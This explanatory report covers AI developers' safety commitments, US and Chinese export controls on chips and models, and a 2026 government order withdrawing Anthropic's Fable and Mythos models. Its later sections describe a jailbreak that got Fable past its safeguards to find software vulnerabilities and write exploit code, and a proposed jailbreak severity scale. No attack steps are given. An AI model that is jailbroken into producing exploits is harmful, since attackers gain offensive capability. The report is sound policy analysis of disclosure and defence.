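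In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), a news report, linked the clause to commercial pressure to release models quickly.

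The argument for the clause letting OpenAI relax its safeguards when a rival releases an unprotected model is that safeguards on one model achieve little if attackers can use another. Suppose the rival's model helps 100 groups attempt an attack. Relaxing OpenAI's safeguards adds no attackers if its model would help only the same 100 groups, but it adds 30 if the model is more capable or easier to obtain and would help 30 more. OpenAI would have to estimate that difference while losing customers to the rival. If it did relax its safeguards, a third company with a similar clause could cite both OpenAI and the rival as reasons to do the same.

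*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, found the new version better organised but said that it "isn't much of a commitment", because it says little about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. Google had already hedged in a similar way in version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, which said that Google's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

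Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its scaling policy replaced the unilateral promise to pause with plans, public goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic kept a promise to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a model that crosses the automated research threshold.

The first promise applies when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The second applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument. It must then match or exceed their overall protection. Neither promise applies if one reckless company is close behind. That is probably the most dangerous situation, and it is also the one in which Anthropic would lose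 the most by pausing.

These conditional promises resemble tit-for-tat, which works only if each player can see what the others are doing. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply. If every developer waits for strong evidence that the others are safe, they could all fail to slow down even though each is willing to.

### The dispute over dropping it

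Anthropic's main reason was that the world's safety depends on all developers, not just the most careful one. If it paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic (2026) also argued that capability thresholds were blurrier than it had expected, governments had been slow to act, and one company could hardly meet the highest safety levels alone.

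Anthropic's record supports the point about blurry thresholds. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. A hard line is difficult to defend when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. But that uncertainty is also a reason to stop earlier, and Anthropic had treated it that way for biological weapons in 2025.

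The argument about competitors is stronger for a long pause than for a short one. A developer that stopped for a year would probably fall far behind, but OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and still released Astra in early September. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused and less careful developers moved ahead. It therefore gave up the promise without knowing how much keeping it would set the company back.

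Criticism of Anthropic grew as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and its chair Max Tegmark criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. That charge is harder to answer now that Anthropic makes no general promise to stop if its safeguards fall behind.

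Anthropic credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. This gives the critics some support, because a promise that bound only Anthropic did influence its rivals, and withdrawing it could influence them too. In the company's defence, keeping a promise it expected to break would have misled the public, and withdrawing it openly was more honest than finding excuses later. Anthropic also still says it would strongly consider pausing in cases its policy does not cover.

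On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is good evidence that a company can hold back without a rule that forces it to. The pause is a smaller step than the one Anthropic promised in 2023, which covered development as well as release. Because the pause is voluntary, Anthropic can end it whenever it likes, including when a competitor releases a better model.

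### When a company breaks its own policy

Anthropic has the most detailed internal process of the three. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, and can report it to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company must investigate, take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if the report is right, and update the board every quarter. It must promptly tell the board about a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, but telling the public is optional. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

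The policy sets out graduated enforcement steps but specifies no sanctions for a breach, such as lost bonuses, dismissals or a compulsory delay to the next model. Employees therefore have to guess what would happen to the person responsible.

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed some minor breaches of its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left some basic techniques out of others, and not designed the tests in one area to show the safety margin that the policy required. It judged the risk minimal and changed the policy, for instance by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. It said the shorter deadline had led to rushed, worse tests, which may well be right. But a company that can rewrite a rule after breaking it will seldom face a serious breach. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can propose a change, and the board can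 approve it after consulting the trust.

Publicity also puts some pressure on companies. In its review of the August risk report, METR told readers that the public version understated how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated, which readers could not have worked out for themselves. Anthropic's policy now requires it to arrange an outside review whenever a risk report covers a model past the automated research threshold and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, with the trust's approval. They cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they can criticise its decisions but not reverse them.

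California can penalise a large developer for not following its published framework, but developers have written documents separate from their scaling policies to comply with the law. OpenAI (2026) introduced a Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover California's law and the EU's code of practice, and described its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for California's requirements. A developer could therefore break a promise in its scaling policy without violating the document that the state enforces, unless both documents contain that promise.

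Investors may have a stronger claim. Anthropic announced in a share prospectus that it had met its research threshold, and American securities law lets investors sue over materially misleading statements in such documents. For a company of Anthropic's size, damages could far exceed California's maximum penalty. According to Zinner, Anthropic revised the relevant paragraph twice in the two weeks after first filing it, adding an admission that it had previously noticed faster progress only afterwards. However, securities law only requires the company to describe the danger accurately, so it would not stop Anthropic from telling investors that a safeguard was missing and then training the next model.

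## How do chip export controls combine cutoffs with tiers?

Under US export controls, a technical cutoff determines whether a chip needs a licence, and the destination and buyer determine how likely the government is to grant one. The cutoff has been easy to design around. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, twice built products that fell just below it, and the government responded by changing what the cutoff measured. Since 2025, the bigger changes have been in who gets a licence. The US had refused almost every sale of advanced chips to China, but has since approved the sale of nearly 880,000.

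### Scoring a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, scores chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits per operation

The formula includes a 2 because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. It counts the bits so that a chip doesn't score higher just because it works with shorter, less precise numbers. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It catches small chips that each score below the limit but that a buyer could combine into something powerful.

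The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) requires a licence to send a data-centre chip to China if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. Nvidia's H100 performs about 494.5 trillion 16-bit steps per second, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824. Dividing that by its area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of 19.4, so it needs a licence under either test. The H20, which Nvidia built for the Chinese market, performs 74 trillion steps per second. Its TPP is 2,368 and its density is 2.9, so neither test required a licence for it.

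The 2023 rule also had a middle tier, in which exporters could notify BIS and wait for its answer instead of applying for a full licence. This tier covered chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 avoided even this requirement, with a TPP 32 points below the 2,400 threshold.

### How Nvidia designed around the cutoff

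The Bureau of Industry and Security's first version of the rule, issued in October 2022, covered only chips that both scored at least 4,800 and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Developers train large models on thousands of connected chips, so a slow connection makes a chip less useful for training. Within weeks Nvidia was selling the A800, a version of its A100 with a slower connection, and the H800 followed in 2023.

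| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Connection speed (GB/s) | Licence for China under the 2022 rule? | Under the 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

The H800 had the same TPP as the H100, so the rule restricted Chinese companies much less than its drafters had intended. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. By then, exporting the chip had required a licence for more than a year, but the requirement didn't affect chips that customers already owned.

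In October 2023, BIS dropped its connection-speed test and added one for performance density. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that BIS described the package as closing loopholes and that the press expected further updates at least once a year. Regular updates make sense when chips improve every year. They also give manufacturers a rough idea of how long they can sell a redesigned chip.

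The second cutoff worked better than the first. A buyer needs nearly seven H20s to match the TPP of one H100, so Nvidia had to give up most of the chip's computing power to stay under the limit. But TPP does not measure memory speed, and the H20 reads from its memory at about 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the H100. When a model writes an answer piece by piece, the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, so the H20 was very good for running models even though it was poor for training them.

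### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get around the cutoff, she would control it "the very next day". But the government did not restrict Nvidia's H20 until April 2025, when it told the company by letter that it now needed an export licence for the H20 and any chip that matched its memory or connection speed. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use.

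In July the government reversed its decision and said it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and faster memory. It is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20, whose sales the government had stopped eight months earlier.

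The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. It left the licence requirement alone and changed the odds of getting one. Applications had faced a "presumption of denial", which means that BIS normally refuses. It now decides case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if the exporter meets conditions that include:

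- total shipments of the product to China and Macau of no more than half its US shipments;
- no delays to orders from American customers;
- tests by an independent American laboratory on samples from each shipment;
- checks by the buyer on who uses the chips remotely.

An exporter that doesn't certify these conditions faces the presumption of denial again. The rule also covers only products that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, so Nvidia can't design a new chip to score 20,999 and get the easier treatment. This makes the rule much harder to game than the 2022 rule. BIS drew the line around existing chips, and the MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, falls just under it.

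BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they don't expect a refusal. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies requested sales of 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868, or about 26%. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the approved chips included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the department added some approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences.

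Case-by-case review lets officials weigh each buyer, but unlike the TPP test, its result depends on who applies it. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, who leads BIS, pushed staff to approve H200 licences, sometimes over other agencies' objections.

Few of the approved chips seem to have reached China at first. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). China was also licensing imports case by case, and the first deliveries came in August (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in its third quarter, then stopped shipping them (Bloomberg, *Nvidia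 Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). These sales are therefore weak evidence of how strict the American system is, since the Chinese government could block a sale that BIS had approved.

### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

The most ambitious attempt to grade countries came in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The AI Diffusion Rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide and, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), added controls on the weights of closed AI models. It sorted countries into three tiers:

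- The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could buy chips with few limits.
- Most other countries faced a cap of about 790 million TPP each through 2027, equal to roughly 50,000 H100s. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, did not count towards the cap, and approved data-centre operators could get more.
- China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo faced a presumption of denial.

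The middle tier was meant to stop China from getting chips through third countries while still letting those countries build data centres. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the broader aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying others willing to accept safety and security conditions.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of its duties took effect. BIS said that the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that chip makers and several allies had also protested. The complaint about status shows a real drawback of grading countries. California's law puts companies in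 a heavier tier because of their revenue, whereas Poland and Switzerland were in the middle tier because Washington trusted them less than it trusted Spain. The administration dropped the rule before anyone could see whether the caps reduced smuggling.

### The rules since November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the rule eighteen months later, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also brought back a smaller version of the middle tier. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter files reports.

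| Destination or buyer | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|
| China and Macau, chips up to roughly the H200's level | Case-by-case review if the exporter meets the conditions |
| China and Macau, stronger chips | Presumption of denial |
| Five countries with a high risk of diversion | Licence needed, with an exemption for American-owned companies |
| Data centres anywhere that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese-owned companies | Licence needed, with case-by-case review |

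The rule on data centres closes a gap in the older controls, under which a Chinese company that couldn't import an H200 could rent one in Malaysia over the internet. BIS now requires a licence when an exporter knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H200s) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Data centres already above this limit have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The limit does not apply to the recommendation systems of shops and social networks.

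This is another notch, since a data centre could supply 750 H200s without a licence but not 800. BIS anticipated one way around the limit and counts linked data centres as one. Morrison Foerster already suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest.

### What happens to companies that break the rules

BIS has a long enforcement ladder, and it doesn't have to climb it in order:

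- A warning letter tells a company that BIS believes it broke the rules but will not seek a penalty.
- In a settlement, the company pays a civil penalty. The maximum for each violation was about $375,000 in 2025, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher.
- A denial order bars a company from any deal involving goods under US export controls.
- The Entity List names foreign organisations that others can't supply without a licence.
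- Prosecutors can bring criminal charges for wilful violations, with a maximum of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each.

The Entity List is a precaution. The government can add an organisation because of what it might do with American technology, without proving that it broke a rule.

Settlements have been large compared with the penalties in state AI laws. Seagate agreed to pay $300 million in 2023 for selling hard drives to Huawei. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, pleaded guilty in 2025 and agreed to pay about $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. In February 2026 Applied Materials settled for about $252 million over shipments of equipment to the Chinese chip maker SMIC, roughly twice the value of the goods.

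The case of the Chinese telecoms company ZTE shows how hard it is to use the harshest penalty. ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017 to selling American technology to Iran and accepted fines and a suspended denial order. BIS activated the order in April 2018, after finding that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff responsible, and ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. President Trump intervened, and by July BIS had lifted the order in exchange for a $1 billion fine and $400 million held as security. As Ayres and Braithwaite would have expected, the order was too drastic to keep in place. The threat still produced a much bigger penalty than BIS would otherwise have got. Seagate's settlement also included a suspended denial order.

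These sanctions work best against companies with assets or business to lose. Suppose a reseller makes a $20 million profit by smuggling $100 million of chips. The maximum civil penalty is $200 million, so the expected penalty exceeds the profit if the chance of paying it is above 10%. A shell company can close before BIS collects anything, so the main threat to the people behind it is prosecution.

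Smuggling has been extensive despite that threat. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because so little of the trade can be observed. On 8 December 2025, prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Trump announced the legal sale of H200s on the same day. The House Foreign Affairs Committee now alleges that some of Nvidia's licence requests relied on possible fronts for smugglers. If the allegation is true, licensed sales can also supply the illegal trade.

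BIS has started to threaten governments as well as companies. Its November rule lists possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. The rule doesn't put these in order or define "tolerating" evasion, so Malaysia, for example, can't know how much smuggling would lead to which response. The vagueness gives BIS room to negotiate, but a country has less reason to tighten its customs checks if it can't tell whether doing so will protect it.

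### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China published its own proposal to add 40 technologies to its export control list. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted, and 23 of the 40 concern AI. The commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country, as Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports. The ministry also gave "ensuring that AI remains under human control" as an aim, according to Chan's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026).

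The prohibited category covers the core technology of large models trained on the most sensitive national data, and high-performance agents for uses such as defence. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a magazine analysis by 荣 (2026), lists three triggers for the restricted category, any one of which is enough for the core technology of a large model: at least 10^26 computing operations, at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), or abilities among the world's top ten. Agents have their own triggers, such as the ability to coordinate at least 60 agents at once with a set level of speed and consistency.

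A trigger that uses several measures is harder to avoid than one that uses a single score. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below the parameter limit but ranks in the top ten. But a model can enter or leave the top ten when a competitor releases something, even if the model hasn't changed, so a company planning a foreign deal may not know which category it will be in by the time it signs.

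The draft also sets different rules for different ways of accessing a model. Foreigners could keep using restricted models through apps, websites and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other software send requests to a model. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) confirms that the controls would exempt API access but cover deploying restricted models overseas. They would also apply when a company sells the technology, licenses it abroad or comes under foreign control. China had just blocked such a deal in April 2026, after the start-up Manus, which had moved from China to Singapore in 2025, agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion.

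The United States has moved the other way on remote access, with a new limit on renting chips and a June order against foreign use of two Anthropic models. The Chinese approach lets companies earn money abroad while keeping the technology at home. It also makes some sense for safety, since a provider can monitor API customers and cut off their access, but can't do either once a customer has the weights.

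The exemption for technology already public is harder to defend on safety grounds. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters, but their open versions would be exempt, as would DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds 2 trillion parameters but would be restricted because it is closed. If the final rules let developers publish new models freely, a company could avoid the controls by releasing its weights to everyone, including the foreign buyers the draft is meant to stop.

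## How is access to a released model withdrawn and restored?

A developer can switch off a model within hours if it runs on the developer's own servers, unlike an exported chip, which the US cannot recall. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict two models, and every customer lost access to both that evening. Access returned in stages over 19 days. Developers act more gradually against individual users, usually beginning by refusing a single request.

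### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against hacking and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models, whether abroad or in the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

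The order was a partial restriction on paper, but it became a total one because Anthropic couldn't sort its users into the groups that the order named. Checking every account holder's passport might not have been enough. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client advisory, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, points out that companies build models into their own tools, some of which switch to the newest model automatically. A foreign employee could use Fable through such a tool without an Anthropic account. The firm calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

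According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government issued the order because it had learned of a jailbreak reported by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government's letter gave no details of its national security concern, and Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

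The government may have tried persuasion first. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that chief executive Dario Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. Those requests probably came before the order, in which case the government went from requests to its harshest measure with no step in between.

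### Was one jailbreak enough?

Anthropic's main objection was that other models could do what Fable had done. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and others found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit code. If Anthropic is right, shutting off Fable did little to hinder attackers, because they could have used any of the other models.

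Anthropic also distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic considered the jailbreak in Amazon's report narrow, and argued that withdrawing models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

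That argument has a mathematical basis. In June, Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, according to *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an analysis in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. If any jailbreak justifies withdrawal, the government can withdraw any model at any time, and the rule no longer helps it decide which ones to withdraw.

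The government had a better case on the first evening than it did two weeks later. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and that only the safeguards separate Fable from those abilities. Officials who saw somebody get past the safeguards could not be sure how much further the method would go. If they thought there was even a 5% chance that it would expose the full abilities of Mythos to the public, it would have been reasonable to shut down access for a few days to find out, because nobody can undo a successful attack on a power grid.

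*Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, a technology analyst's essay in Stratechery, says that Anthropic's cautious roll-out may well have been justified, but that anyone can try to jailbreak a model once it is public. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed Anthropic's own marketing. He wrote that if a company describes its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

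But the uncertainty justified only a short shutdown, and this one lasted 19 days. The government could also have asked for a narrower restriction. Fable already screened requests about hacking, so Anthropic could have blocked all of them during the investigation and kept the model available for other uses. Officials might not have trusted a wider filter after seeing somebody bypass the existing one, but their own experts could have tested it over a weekend.

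Other experts questioned the motive. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". He called it cartoonish for an administration that wanted to sell advanced chips to China to ban the British from using American models. There was some reason for suspicion, because in February the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a contract dispute in which the company wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. These events don't show that the June order was a punishment. But without a published test for withdrawing a model, neither Anthropic nor the government could show whether the company had been treated differently from OpenAI.

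Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected the order to drive Chinese-born researchers out of American laboratories and make investors doubt American AI companies. Ball thought some people who worry about extinction from AI might welcome the order because it could slow development. It is a poor tool for slowing development, since it covered the release of two models and left Anthropic free to train the next one.

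The order may also have discouraged people from looking for jailbreaks. A developer that expects to have its best model withdrawn has a reason not to search hard for ways past its safeguards, or to keep quiet about those it finds, just as British drivers who expect to lose their licence have a reason to hide a seizure. A milder first response, such as a deadline for fixing the flaw, would make reporting safer.

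### The staged return

Although both models disappeared at once, the government let them back in steps.

| Date (2026) | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to a small number of vetted partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Government approves its return for selected US organisations |
| 30 June | Export controls lifted | Export controls lifted |
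| 1 July | Back for users worldwide | Access restored, with talks continuing about more partners |

Some websites wrongly give 18 June as the date of Fable's return, when both models were still off.

Mythos came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. Bove reports that the approval covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an AI newsletter's account, quotes the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that negotiations had produced "significant progress". The order is understandable because the government knew who would be using Mythos and could presumably hold them responsible, while Fable was open to strangers and depended entirely on its safeguards.

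To restore access to Fable, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests than before during ordinary coding and debugging.

Anthropic made several promises to the government when the controls ended:

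- Government evaluators will get early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and can test the safeguards before a broad release.
- The company will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, tell the government about them, and share the new safeguards for testing.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

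These promises have no penalty attached, but Anthropic now knows what could happen if it neglects them. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that the risk of another shutdown could have hindered the sale. The episode resembles the American denial order against ZTE in 2018, which the government also lifted in return for concessions, though only after about three months. But ZTE had broken the law, while nobody has said which rule Anthropic broke.

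After June, it is much harder for frontier developers to doubt that a government would switch off a model with hundreds of millions of users. This should make them more willing to comply with milder requests. The threat would be even more effective if developers knew what would trigger it.

### Scoring how bad a jailbreak is

Anthropic's answer was a common scale. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with its Glasswing partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It has five levels: None (CJS-0), Low (1), Medium (2), High (3) and Critical (4). The level depends on four scores, which the draft calls axes:

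- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The scorer adds the scores on the four axes to get an initial level. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, regardless of the other axes. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant five, a Critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a Low one.

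The final level can be higher than the initial level if the scorer thinks the calculation underestimates the danger, but it can't be lower. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: the output is severe enough on its own, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with others. The rule against lowering the level is a sensible precaution against a developer that wants to keep its model on sale, but a developer that does the scoring can easily get around it by giving a low score for capability gain, which lowers the initial level.

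Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in Log4j, logging software built into a huge number of programs. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find the flaw, and scores that jailbreak at different times.

The example assumes that no other tool or model could find the flaw in December 2021. The jailbreak therefore counts as a capability gain for an attacker, and the scorer goes on to the other three axes. The technique might be narrow and unreliable, which would keep the total down. But the scorer could still raise the final level, because Anthropic's first reason for doing so covers a critical, hard-to-find vulnerability in widely used software.

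The model does the same thing in both cases, but today the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. The jailbreak therefore adds no capability and is rated CJS-0, even if it works on the first attempt and anyone can find the technique online.

By this standard, the jailbreak that led to the June order would probably rate CJS-0 or close to it, if Anthropic is right that older models could do everything in Amazon's report. The result suits Anthropic, which drafted the scale within weeks of losing its best models. But the reasoning holds up, because withdrawing a model protects people only from things that attackers can't easily do without it.

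It creates a problem over time, though. Suppose a careless developer releases an unprotected model that can find flaws no other model could find. A jailbreak that gets another developer's model to find the same flaws would then rate CJS-0, so that developer would have less reason to fix it just as attackers were getting more help. OpenAI's policy of possibly relaxing its safeguards when a rival releases a high-risk system raises the same difficulty.

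Resilient Cyber welcomes the scale but warns that it could repeat the mistakes of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. For years, American federal agencies used CVSS scores to decide how fast to fix a flaw. The scores measured how bad a flaw could be in theory, but not whether anyone was exploiting it or whether an attacker could reach the affected system. The government's cybersecurity agency has since replaced deadlines based on CVSS scores with a method that includes such factors. None of Anthropic's four axes measures whether attackers are using a jailbreak, although the company gave active attacks on power grids or banks as an example of the most severe class.

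The newsletter also points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. Anthropic can't know everywhere its customers have installed its model, so each customer would have to adjust the score for its own systems, which most organisations never did with CVSS.

Proposals differ on who should own the scale. Resilient Cyber prefers an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security standards and already has a draft scoring system for AI. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project and acknowledges the bias. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, proposed its own version. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and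 ease of deployment. A shared industry scale would mean that developers don't each have to invent their own, but the companies would still grade the faults in their own products.

Researchers outside those companies also need somewhere to report what they find. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* says that developers often provide no clear route to the right team, so its authors had to rely on personal contacts. Anthropic now has an open, unpaid programme for reporting jailbreaks that help with hacking, but a restricted one for those involving chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. The article attributes the difference to outside pressure after the June order rather than to the size of the risk.

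A severity scale would let a government say in advance when it would withdraw a model, though even an excellent scale would not settle when it should. For example, the government could announce that it would ask questions at CJS-2, expect a fix within a few days at CJS-3, and consider a shutdown only at CJS-4. For its own part, Anthropic has promised to start putting preliminary fixes in place as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

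### Approving customers for GPT-5.6

While Fable was still off, the government tried a different method with OpenAI. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff on 24 June that officials had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners first. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", and describes the request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request came out of conversations with two White House offices, responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology respectively.

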